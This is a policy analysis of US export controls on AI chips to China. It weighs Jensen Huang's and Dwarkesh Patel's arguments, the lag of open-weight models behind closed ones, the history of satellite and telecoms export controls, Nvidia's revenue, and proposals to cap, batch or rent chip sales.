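Huang describes AI as a five-layer cake, with energy at the bottom, applications at the top, and chips and models in between. He wants the United States to win at every layer. He asked Patel why one layer should lose a whole market to help another. He also said it would be "a horrible outcome" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first, because other countries would then find that free Chinese models ran best on Chinese hardware.

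Patel replied that labs can adapt their models to different chips, as Anthropic does with Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. Huang said this took a lot of work, which is true, and that a company in a poorer country would prefer a model that worked well immediately. But a Chinese lab that wants foreign users has a good reason to make its models run well on the chips those users already own.

The larger problem is that American success in one layer of the AI industry can help Chinese rivals in another. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's strength in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread on. Nvidia can sell chips to a data center even when American model companies lose business there to Chinese competitors.

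Patel asked what good it would do for China to use Nvidia's chips if it used them to find the flaws in American software first. "It's not good," Huang said. "So let's not let it happen." He didn't explain how Nvidia could prevent it after selling the chips.

### Can Nvidia's chips be better and replaceable?

Patel accused Huang of contradicting himself by claiming both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were far better, and that a ban achieved nothing because China would do the same things without Nvidia's chips. Huang answered, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have."

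This resolves the contradiction about customers. A company can prefer Nvidia's chips but buy Huawei's when it has to, so a ban can shift market share from Nvidia to Huawei.

It doesn't resolve the contradiction about capability. Huang said that Chinese companies used twice as many of Huawei's chips. On paper that is more than enough, because Huawei's 910C is closer to the H200 than Patel suggested. A lab that wanted 100,000 H200s could use about 150,000 910Cs instead. But Huawei was already selling every chip it could make, so the lab would be taking most of them from other Chinese buyers.

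When Patel said that better chips meant more compute, Huang first answered that the chips were better because they were easier to program. Then he accepted the point: "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought the benefits to American industry were worth it. His position was consistent, but in taking it he gave up the claim that a ban makes no difference to what China can do.

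Huang's two claims could also both be true at different times, since a ban would deny China much less once Huawei could make enough chips. But Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and total output.

### Uranium, missile casings and cars

Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses but which he said the United States doesn't want to send abroad. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" because China can make chips itself. Patel also quoted Amodei, who likened chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Patel argued that chip sales don't create lasting dependence, since Tesla's cars and Apple's iPhones sold well in China but Chinese rivals still took over the market.

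| Feature | Enriched uranium | Cars | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military uses | Both, depending on enrichment | Mostly civilian | Both, often on the same chip |
| Can China make its own? | Yes | Yes, in huge numbers | Yes, but not enough |
| Effect of quantity | A bomb needs a minimum amount | Each car serves a few people | Training a given model needs a minimum, and more chips run more copies |
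| Cost of changing supplier | Moderate, because fuel has to fit the reactor | Low | Substantial, but falling |
| Can outsiders check its use? | Inspectors can account for the material | Rarely necessary | Difficult after a sale |

Uranium and advanced chips both have civilian and military uses, but the analogy supports Patel less than he thought. Countries do export low-enriched uranium as reactor fuel, under inspection, so the analogy could equally support selling chips with strict monitoring. It also fits the threshold view better than Patel's own, since a country with too little uranium can't build a bomb. China already has nuclear weapons, and a little more uranium would hardly change the danger it poses. Huang's objection is mistaken too, because China can both enrich uranium and make chips, and the issue in each case is whether it can make enough.

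Amodei's comparison exaggerates the danger of chips, most of which do harmless work. But the exaggeration doesn't affect its logic, which is that making part of a product doesn't cancel out the harm the buyer does with it.

Huang had a better answer to the car analogy. He said a driver can change brands easily, whereas programmers build years of work around a type of processor, such as x86, the design used in most personal computers. But he didn't respond to the iPhone example. The iPhone also ties its users to apps and services, and Chinese phone makers still succeeded. Apple moved its Macs off x86 once it could design its own processors, and a Chinese company with its own chips and software could do something similar.

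### How much is extra time worth?

Patel argues that a head start lets an American lab find out what its new model can do before China has one like it, so that software companies can fix the flaws it reveals. This works only if the lab shares its findings during that time, as Anthropic did, and the companies act on them.

The first step has worked fairly well. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July 2026 that at hacking, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June 2026, on three simulated networks. Moonshot, which developed Kimi, had released the model in October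 and published its weights in November.

That result supports Huang's claim that Chinese labs could get enough compute for a model of this kind. It also fits Patel's prediction that they would get there later.

Fixing the flaws has been harder. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October", a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that left responders overstretched. A repair can also help attackers, because they can locate the flaw from the changed code. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested this with GLM 5.3, another Chinese open-weight model. The model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

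A longer lead helps even if companies can't fix every flaw before it ends. Suppose a new model reveals 10,000 flaws and companies can fix 1,000 a month. A six-month lead would leave 4,000 unfixed, while a three-month lead would leave 7,000. Attackers with fewer chips would also take longer to find the remaining flaws.

Chip controls are less effective once a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights, because criminals anywhere can then run the model on whatever hardware they have. The controls can delay the training of such a model, but after its release they limit only how many copies people in China can run.

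### Has the shortage held China back?

Patel told Huang that DeepSeek's founder and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team had called compute their bottleneck. The founder of MiniMax made the same complaint in December 2026. A developer with a disappointing model has an obvious reason to blame a lack of chips. But sellers have also asked Chinese buyers to pay three times the previous year's price for H200 servers, which would be odd if the buyers had all the compute they needed.

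The gap between models is smaller than the gap in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days since a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. The gap grows every day until a new release reduces it, so a single reading can mislead.

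Averages give a steadier measure of the gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a similar gap, 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best closed models double that length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can.

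Other measures give a larger gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can practise for public tests, so the private ones are probably the better guide.

All these figures compare open models with closed ones, so they measure China's position only indirectly. A Chinese company may have a better model that it hasn't published, and Raschka notes that American labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. One result in his comparison is good evidence for Huang, because it shows that chips aren't enough on their own. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi, even though Amazon can buy all the advanced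 chips it can afford.

### Why a small gap doesn't settle the matter

It is tempting to conclude from a gap of four months that the controls failed. But their effect is

gap with controls − gap without controls

and nobody can observe the second number. Suppose China would have had twice as much compute without the controls. With the growth rates assumed earlier, the gap would have been about four months smaller, and Chinese models would have drawn level. If scarcity had instead taught Chinese labs tricks that exactly made up for the missing chips, the gap would have been four months either way. The same observation fits both stories.

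The gap could be small even if chips matter a great deal. Copying a leader takes fewer resources than leading, particularly with distillation. Chinese labs also had Nvidia chips from before the controls, and others that they rented or smuggled. The gap therefore shows how China did under controls that still left its labs with substantial access to Nvidia chips.

But opponents of sales can't assume that the controls caused all of China's compute shortage. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts spending on China's AI build-out at 15–20% of American investment. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, but they would probably still have far less compute than American companies.

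In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert was surprised that the best closed models hadn't pulled further ahead of open ones, given how much more compute their makers had. This is evidence against a simple version of the marginal view, in which more chips always produce a proportionally larger lead. Lambert adds that closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores, so the scores may understate their advantage.

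A better test may have begun in November 2026, when Parekh reports that the American government and AI labs moved to block smuggling, overseas rentals and distillation all at once. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. If the gap stays at three or four months through 2027 despite much tighter limits, Huang's view will look considerably better. If it widens, the chip limits may not be the only cause, because Chinese labs will also have lost American models to copy. A lab with plenty of chips but no access to those models would help to separate the two effects.

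## What lost sales cost American firms: satellites, telecoms equipment and Nvidia

Huang also argued that export limits weaken the industry they are meant to protect. He told Patel that such policies had already pushed American telecoms firms out of "basically the world". Other critics often cite commercial satellites, because American firms lost much of that market after Congress tightened export rules in 1999.

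There is good evidence that export controls cost firms sales. There is much less evidence that they also damage firms' research, and the argument that they do is especially weak for Nvidia, which in 2026 could sell nearly every chip it made.

### Satellites become munitions

On February 15, 1996, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-made satellite tilted as it took off and crashed into a village. Two other Chinese rockets had exploded with American satellites aboard since 1992. After each failure the satellite's maker, Hughes or Loral, shared technical information with Chinese engineers so that insurers would cover later launches. Space rockets and ballistic missiles use much the same technology, and the US government eventually fined the companies for helping without a licence. *Satellites, Security, and Scandal* (Lamb, 2005) describes how Congress, during a wider fight with President Clinton,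 passed a law that put all communications satellites on the State Department's munitions list from 1999.

The munitions rules, known as ITAR (International Traffic in Arms Regulations), applied to an American part wherever it went. If a European company put $1 million of American parts into a $100 million satellite, it needed American permission to re-export the satellite. The Commerce Department's usual rule exempts foreign products if controlled American parts make up less than 25% of their value. Some European firms designed satellites without American parts, and in 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites.

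The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) reports that the American share of satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. An earlier study by the bureau estimated lost foreign sales at $588 million a year for 2003–06, and the 2014 survey's total for 2009–12 averages $250 million to $500 million a year. *AIA*, a news report on the industry's trade association, gives the association's much higher estimate of $20.8 billion for 1999–2009, or about $1.9 billion a year.

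BIS produced the 2014 figure by asking companies to choose a range for their lost sales and adding up the answers. Only 35% of the 995 organisations that used the export system reported any loss, and two put theirs above $100 million. A company can't know for certain which contracts it would have won, and one that dislikes the rules has a reason to guess high. The Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry* concedes that much of the earlier evidence was anecdotal.

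### How much of the fall did the rule cause?

The official studies compared the industry before and after 1999 and asked companies what had gone wrong. They had no comparison group of similar firms that the rule didn't cover, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of other events at the time.

CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002) blames the rule for lost market share, but also mentions exchange rates, new foreign suppliers, European industrial policy and too many satellite factories. It notes that the rule was the only one of these causes that came from the US government. That is a good reason to look at the rule first, but it doesn't show how much damage the rule did.

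CSIS's most striking evidence is that imports rose from 19% of the satellites and parts used in the United States in 1998 to 49% in 1999 and 71% in 2000. But a satellite usually takes at least three years from order to launch, so buyers had probably ordered many of those imports before the rule existed.

*The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020) makes the best case against blaming the rule. The American share began to recover by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, with the rule still in force. The low point followed the dot-com crash, and the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt around that time. Even the good years of 1996–98 were mostly a product of strict controls, because many of the satellites launched in those years were ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied.

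Hoffner also found that the best-selling model of the supposedly ITAR-free satellites contained American parts whose makers had neglected to get licences. The satellite's manufacturer had abandoned the line by 2013.

The recovery is strong evidence that the rule did no permanent damage, though 2013 alone is weak evidence because a few expensive launches can change one year's share a lot. The rule may still have done harm, since the share might have recovered sooner or gone higher without it. It probably made a bad slump worse. CSIS's account of an industry with spare factories helps explain why, since a satellite maker that lost a foreign order in 2002 had few other customers waiting.

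### The reform kept China out

Much of the burden fell on sales to allies that the US government didn't want to stop. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) records 1,935 applications in 2011 to send satellite parts to 36 friendly countries. Officials approved 95.7% of them without conditions and refused or returned 0.3% (about six). Companies still faced delays and paperwork, and their customers couldn't be sure in advance that a licence would be granted.

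The departments concluded that strict controls on ordinary satellites brought no security benefit, because other countries sold equivalents. Congress let the President return control of these satellites' export to the Commerce Department, and the change took effect in November 2014. But the government still restricted exports to China. Under the departments' plan, a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would still need a licence to go to China, and officials would refuse it by default.

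The reform is therefore a poor precedent for selling AI chips to China, but a better one for keeping licences quick and rare everywhere else. BIS's November 2026 rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, could repeat the mistake of 1999 if it delays ordinary customers for months. But those customers would struggle to retaliate as the Europeans did, because no foreign company has large numbers of comparable chips to spare.

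Another part of the satellite history does support the market-access case. According to The Space Review, no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American rules after 1999. European and Israeli firms got the orders, which cost the American economy an estimated $1.5 billion to $3 billion. China also developed its own satellite platform, the DFH-4, and sold it to countries that were wary of American rules. Supporters of chip sales expect something similar from Huawei. But China was building up its space industry anyway, and Hoffner points out that the country launched its first test satellite for a rival to GPS in 2000.

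### Did policy destroy American telecoms equipment?

Huang blamed export limits, the kind of policy Patel was arguing for. Huang gave no examples, and the industry's history doesn't support his claim.

Lucent, the equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996, lent heavily to new phone companies so they could buy its products. Many of those companies failed when the telecoms boom ended, and in 2006 Lucent merged with Alcatel, a French rival. Nortel, a Canadian firm, suffered in the same crash, then had an accounting scandal and filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Both had made and sold equipment in China, so neither lost the Chinese market to an American ban.

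Huawei grew too early for the recent controls to explain its rise. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) says it became the world's largest telecoms equipment maker in 2012. BIS put it on the Entity List, the main American export blacklist, in May 2019. By then Huawei had benefited from a huge home market, low prices and state-backed credit for its foreign customers.

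Other government decisions may have mattered more. European countries settled on one standard for digital mobile phones in the 1990s, while the United States let its carriers choose among incompatible ones. The single standard gave Ericsson and Nokia a large, uniform market. American policy may therefore have hurt American firms, but through phone standards rather than export limits.

The telecoms example also weakens the case for market access, because Huawei overtook its foreign rivals even though they had sold in China for years. It does support the fear that a Chinese company can use its home market to grow and then win customers abroad, but it is much less clear that keeping Nvidia in that market would prevent this.

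### What happened to firms with blacklisted customers

Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts, had a comparison group, which the satellite studies lacked. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese companies and institutions to its export lists, and found their American suppliers in a database of business relationships. They then compared each supplier with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer. A recession or a new tariff should affect both groups, so a gap that opens after the listing is probably due to the controls.

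Within 20 trading days of a listing, the average supplier's shares had fallen about 2.5% more than general market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million in market value. Across 156 suppliers, the loss totaled about $130 billion.

Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison firms, and their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. Banks also lent them less and charged them more for loans.

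During those three years, the suppliers gained no significant number of new customers at home or in friendly countries to replace the Chinese customers they lost. They also cut off more of their *unlisted* Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared that these firms would resell to listed ones. The listed Chinese companies adjusted better. They replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers barely changed.

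This is good evidence that controls hurt sellers, but it has limits. The $130 billion is what investors thought the news would cost, which may include fears of Chinese retaliation or further controls. The study counts customers, not how much each one buys, so it could miss increased sales to existing customers. That matters little for a typical machinery maker but a great deal for Nvidia, whose existing customers want more chips than it can supply.

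The study also doesn't measure research spending. Spending on buildings and equipment didn't fall significantly, which the economists take as a sign that the firms' long-term opportunities hadn't changed much.

Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli later found, in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, that mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns, and that the funds' managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so the costs of controls probably affect more trade than they used to.

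### Nvidia and the $50 billion market

In 2025 Huang estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips was worth about $50 billion a year. In August 2026 Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of $108 billion, excluding data-centre computing sales to China. At that rate its annual revenue would be $432 billion, and winning the entire Chinese market would add about 12%.

Nvidia's recent growth is also large compared with the Chinese market. In April 2026 Patel put Nvidia's revenue at about $60 billion a quarter. The increase from that level to $108 billion a quarter adds about $192 billion a year, nearly four times Huang's estimate for China.

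The estimate may now be too low. By October 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than $35 billion of workstation cards alone, at list price. If the market were worth $100 billion, winning all of it would add 23% to Nvidia's revenue. China would then provide about 19% of the total, compared with 26% before the 2022 controls. But Nvidia would be unlikely to win all of it, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

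### A ban costs less when chips are scarce

These percentages depend on Nvidia being able to make the extra chips. Huang told Patel that demand exceeded supply along the whole chain, from chip factories to the plumbers who fit out data centres. As long as that is true, a chip that Nvidia can't sell in China can usually go to someone else.

Let S be the number of chips Nvidia can make, D the number that customers outside China want, and C the number it could sell in China. The sales it loses to a ban are

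min(S, D + C) − min(S, D)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose customers outside China want 120 chips and Chinese customers want 15.

| Chips Nvidia can make | Sales with China open | Sales with China closed | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 125 | 125 | 120 | 5 |
| 150 | 135 | 120 | 15 |

Satellite makers had idle factories in 2002, which puts them in the bottom row. Nvidia in 2026 was in or near the top row.

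A ban can cost Nvidia money even when chips are in short supply. Chinese buyers would bid up prices, so excluding them might lower what everyone else pays. Nvidia also lost billions on the H20 in 2025 because it had designed the chip for China and couldn't easily sell it elsewhere. That loss came from a sudden change in the rules. Under a stable ban, Nvidia would have avoided most of it by never making the chips.

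Losing Chinese sales could also limit future supply. Huang said that suppliers build factories for Nvidia because they know it can sell what they make. Chinese orders might persuade them to build more, which would eventually help American customers too. This argument is reasonable when suppliers doubt that demand will last. But in 2026 they already had customers outside China waiting, and Patel put Nvidia's purchase commitments at nearly $100 billion, so Chinese orders would probably have given them little extra reason to build.

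### Does less revenue mean less research?

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) uses an economic model in which American chipmakers lose access to Chinese commercial customers. In the model, their revenue falls, they invest less in research, and their products eventually become less competitive. The model can help estimate what a complete break might cost, but it can't predict whether a particular company would cut its research.

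A firm that loses sales may cancel research projects because it is short of cash or, even with plenty of cash, because too few customers can buy the result. One company in the 2014 satellite survey gave the second reason, asking, "why develop products with limited customers?" A hundred respondents had changed their research spending because of export controls, although some were universities worried about working with foreign students and partners.

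Nvidia doesn't seem to be short of cash for research. When Patel asked why it didn't develop several completely different kinds of chip at once, Huang answered, "Oh, we could. It's just that we don't have a better idea." He added that with more money he would put more into the company's existing design, so extra revenue might have some effect.

The size of the market matters more for some projects than for others. A company should pursue a project if

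profit per chip × expected number of chips > cost of the research

A ban mainly threatens projects that were barely worth doing. Suppose a project costs $5 billion and is expected to earn $20 billion if Nvidia can sell everywhere. Losing a tenth of the customers cuts that to $18 billion, and the project still goes ahead. If it is expected to earn only $5.3 billion, the same loss cuts that to $4.8 billion, and Nvidia drops it.

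The available evidence doesn't show a general fall in research. CSIS's 2024 analysis *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined thirty firms' research spending, patents and earnings calls and found no substantial evidence of harm. Nvidia's revenue has grown greatly since then, so a shortage of research money has become less likely.

### When the argument would regain its force

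The research argument would become stronger if supply caught up with demand. Huang expects this fairly soon. He told Patel that no chipmaking bottleneck lasts longer than two or three years, because suppliers rush to fix it. If he is right, Nvidia could have chips to spare by about 2029, and a ban would then cost it sales.

Demand could also fall. According to Patel, five large cloud companies provide 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and some of them design their own AI chips. Suppose Nvidia can make 150 chips, but a slump in AI spending cuts demand outside China from 120 to 60. The 15 chips it could sell in China would then be a fifth of its sales, and it would have no other buyers for them. Its position would be much closer to that of a satellite maker after the dot-com crash.

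Supporters of access can reply that waiting for a slump would be too late. By then Chinese developers may have moved their code to Huawei's chips, and Nvidia couldn't easily win them back. This is the best version of the lost-sales argument, because it gives a reason to oppose a ban even if the ban costs little today. But it assumes that Beijing would let Nvidia keep those customers in the meantime, and in 2026 Beijing left licensed H200s sitting in Hong Kong.

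## Proposals to sell or rent under limits

Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep using American chips, while critics want China to have as little computing power as possible. Four proposals from 2025 and 2026 are meant to give each side part of what it wants by limiting the quality, number or delivery pace of the chips sold, or by renting chips out instead of selling them.

Two of the proposals would cap China's total compute, but estimates of that total are too uncertain to show whether any sales would fit under the caps. Renting avoids that problem, but it gives Washington control only if Chinese customers accept American oversight, and so far they seem to have rented elsewhere.

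| Proposal | Assumption from the market-access case | Assumption from the chokepoint case | What officials must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling threshold | Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them | Chips much better than China's own, or too many of them, would strengthen Chinese AI | China's best mass-produced chip, and both countries' total compute |
| Fixed advantage | Nvidia should compete with Huawei for Chinese customers | America's lead in total compute matters most | Both countries' total compute, including smuggled chips and chips that have worn out |
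| Gradual release | Some sales do little harm and help Nvidia | Control over supply is leverage | Chips delivered, and whether Beijing keeps its promises |
| Renting | Chinese demand is worth serving | A seller loses control of a chip once it is delivered | Who the customers are and how much compute each one uses |

### The rolling threshold

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in August 2025 to object to export limits based on what American firms can make. He argued that if China is always allowed to buy America's fourth-best chip, or a Blackwell with half its performance removed, every American advance improves what China can buy.

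He proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that follows Chinese progress instead. American firms could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best one it makes in commercial quantities. China's total compute, from domestic and imported chips, could not exceed a tenth of America's. Intelligence agencies would assess China's chips once a year, and BIS would use the results to set limits on TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth.

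In an invented example, "marginally better" means 10% better and America's total compute stays at 1,000 units, so China's cap is 100.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of China's best mass-produced chip | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Highest score American firms may sell | 110 | 132 | 165 |
| Compute from China's own chips | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Room for American chips under the cap | 60 | 30 | 0 |

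As China advances, American firms would be allowed to sell it better chips but fewer of them. This partly answers Rhodium Group's objection that a sliding scale rewards Chinese progress, because each increase in China's output also reduces the number of chips it can buy.

The room for American chips shrinks only if China's compute grows by more than the cap does, and the cap rises with America's compute. If the American total had doubled to 2,000 by the third year, the cap would be 200, leaving room for 100 units of American chips.

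The bottom row also assumes that Nvidia has sold nothing in earlier years. If it sells the full 60 units in the first year, China reaches its cap of 100 immediately. Huawei then adds another 60 units by the third year, which takes China to 160, and Washington can only block further sales. To keep China under the cap, officials would have to forecast Huawei's output for as long as the exported chips last.

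The 10% cap is also ambiguous. Moolenaar wrote of China's "aggregate compute" but described it as the sum of Chinese production and chips sold to China. If the cap covers a single year's new chips, it probably leaves room for sales, because Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. If it covers all installed chips, it may leave none, since most estimates put China's compute at around a tenth of America's or more.

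### The SCALE Act

In April 2026 Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act. It sets the ceiling at 110% of the performance of China's best qualifying chip. The ceiling can't fall from year to year unless the Commerce Secretary identifies a specific security threat, which gives chip designers some assurance. But the bill halves the cap on total compute to 5% of America's, and the cap includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

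If each performance measure had its own limit and the Ascend 910C set the standard, the limits would be a TPP of about 13,200 and memory bandwidth of about 3.5 terabytes a second. The H200 would exceed both. Even the H20, which David Sacks called "deprecated", would be barred because its memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes a second, though its TPP is well under the limit. Nvidia would have to design another chip for China, and its losses on the H20 give it good reason to hesitate.

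The 910C might not set the standard, though. A Chinese chip counts only if its makers produce enough of it to meet a quarter of annual demand from China and the other countries the bill covers. If no chip qualifies, the government must refuse every sale. Huawei's most numerous chip in 2026 was the Ascend 950PR, with expected output of 750,000. That is 21% of China's expected domestic supply of 3.5 million chips, and buyers were waiting for more, so the chip's share of demand would be even smaller. Measuring demand by computing power instead of number of chips could give a different answer. The bill also excludes chips made outside China, which would probably rule out any 910C built with TSMC's dies.

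Even if a chip qualified, China was probably already over the 5% cap. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that amount would be an even larger percentage of the American total.

One of the bill's stated aims is to hold back Chinese chipmakers by "crowding out their domestic markets with United States AI hardware". On these figures, it would block all sales for now, so no Chinese chipmaker would lose customers to US hardware. Exports could begin only after Huawei could mass-produce a chip, when it would be mostly too late to slow the company by taking its customers.

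The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action since it was introduced.

### A fixed advantage in total compute

The proposal that AI Frontiers published two days before Moolenaar introduced his bill is stricter about chip quality but looser about quantity. American firms could sell chips no better than the best ones widely available from Chinese makers. The United States would keep about eight or nine times as much compute as China, compared with ten times in Moolenaar's letter and twenty in the bill.

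Before 2022, American policy generally aimed to stay one or two generations ahead in important technologies. The Biden administration then abandoned that approach, and Jake Sullivan, its national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". The AI Frontiers proposal would return to a limited lead, measured by total compute instead of chip generations.

At the growth rates assumed earlier for the Huang–Patel debate, a compute lead of 8 to 1 would put American developers roughly 12 months ahead, 10 to 1 about 14 months and 20 to 1 about 18 months. The strictest of these caps would therefore give them about six months more than the loosest. That could matter a lot if American companies use the time to repair their software, but it is a smaller difference than the ratios suggest.

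A fixed ratio also lets China's compute grow as fast as America's. This keeps America's relative lead steady, but doesn't limit how many copies of a hacking model China could run.

The January 2026 rule instead caps exports of a chip at half of its American sales. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that this would allow up to 850,000 H200s, assuming that Americans had bought 85% of the two million sold. AI Frontiers thought the rule could allow as many as two million. The cap is easier to enforce than a national ratio because it depends on sales that Nvidia can count, whereas a ratio requires officials to know how many working chips China has. But the cap doesn't account for the chips China already owns.

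### How wrong could the estimates be?

AI Frontiers estimates the current American advantage at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. If the United States has 1,000 units, China has 111 at the first ratio and 83 at the second. If the target were 9 to 1, officials who believed the first ratio would allow no sales, while those who believed the second would allow 28 units, about a third of what China already had.

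Much of the uncertainty is about Huawei, because estimates of its 2025 output differ by about 600,000 chips. If those were all 910Cs, they would have the computing power of about 450,000 H200s, more than half the number of chips BIS approved for sale to China by May 2026. Officials would also need to know how many chips smugglers brought in and how soon older ones wear out.

AI Frontiers questions whether an annual intelligence assessment, as Moolenaar wants, would solve this. Spy agencies aren't set up to follow commercial markets, and one mistake would affect a full year of orders. It proposes using industry estimates as well, and choosing in advance which kind of mistake to risk.

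At least while chips are scarce, officials do less harm by overestimating China's compute than by underestimating it. If they overestimate it, Nvidia loses some Chinese sales for a year but can probably sell most of those chips to other buyers. If they underestimate it, the extra chips run in China for several years.

### Small batches in return for concessions

Four days after President Trump approved H200 sales to China, Phillips-Robins (2025) suggested a simpler way to limit them in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*. BIS can specify in each licence how many chips it covers and when it expires, and can revoke it at any time. The agency could approve a small batch, wait for Beijing to deliver rare earths or make some other concession, and then approve the next.

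The administration had already done something similar in the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump announced partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates involving millions of advanced Nvidia chips. The first approvals, six months later, covered only 35,000. Lutnick had reportedly delayed them until Emirati leaders followed through on promises to invest in the United States.

Selling in small batches limits how many chips China can get before breaking a promise. Suppose the United States plans to sell 400,000 chips in eight equal batches, and China stops shipping magnets after the second. China then has 100,000 chips instead of 400,000. But this works only while China expects another batch that it wants. After the last batch arrives, China has no further reason to keep its promise, so the United States would do better not to announce a final total.

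Officials wouldn't need a precise estimate of China's compute, which is an advantage, but they would still need some idea of how many chips are too many. Phillips-Robins thought that if the total stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the chips would only replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or used remotely. That seems optimistic, because a company short of compute can buy the legal chips and keep its other sources.

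The H200's record in 2026 exposed a bigger weakness. Washington released the chips slowly, but Beijing let in even fewer than Washington had licensed. Threatening to withhold the next batch gives Washington little leverage if the last one may still be in a Hong Kong warehouse. The Gulf states were easier to bargain with because they wanted the chips and had no domestic chipmaker like Huawei to protect.

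Trading chips for concessions could also put off allies, as Christopher Padilla warned about the magnet deal. Phillips-Robins wants to combine limited chip sales with tougher controls on chipmaking equipment, including a complete ban on selling ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. The Dutch government would have to agree to the ban.

### Renting instead of selling

RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposes renting American chips to Chinese customers over the internet. An American company would buy the chips from Nvidia, keep them in its own data centre and charge for their use. Nvidia would still make a sale, and the data-centre company would earn rent.

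The main attraction of renting chips rather than selling them is that the United States could take the compute back. Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of compute, China has 40 of its own, and Chinese customers buy or rent 60 of the American units. The United States then has 940 units left and China has 100, a ratio of 9.4 to 1. If Washington later cuts China off, rented chips return to American users and the ratio rises to 25 to 1. If the chips had been sold, the ratio would stay at 9.4 to 1 until those chips wore out. A rental cut-off would also hurt Chinese customers immediately, unlike a ban on new sales to companies that already own their chips.

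The owner of the data centre also knows how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so it can work out, without reading any code, the largest model that customer could be training. AI Frontiers argues that providers could use this to detect and stop large training runs. They could also offer American models without handing over the weights, so that customers couldn't retrain them to remove safeguards. Moolenaar's letter also supports renting, with customer checks, a log of each computing job and a ban on military users.

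### Would Chinese companies rent from Americans?

Chinese companies already rent American chips, mostly in other countries. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, another type of Blackwell. That is $80,000 per chip, which supports RAND's point about revenue, but the rent went to a Japanese company.

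In May 2026 Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks they probably prefer to rent in other countries because they know that Washington can collect intelligence more easily on American soil. American law allows the government to obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. This oversight makes renting attractive to Washington but deters Chinese customers. Beijing, which worried about hidden tracking in the H20, is unlikely to want its leading labs using computers that American officials can monitor.

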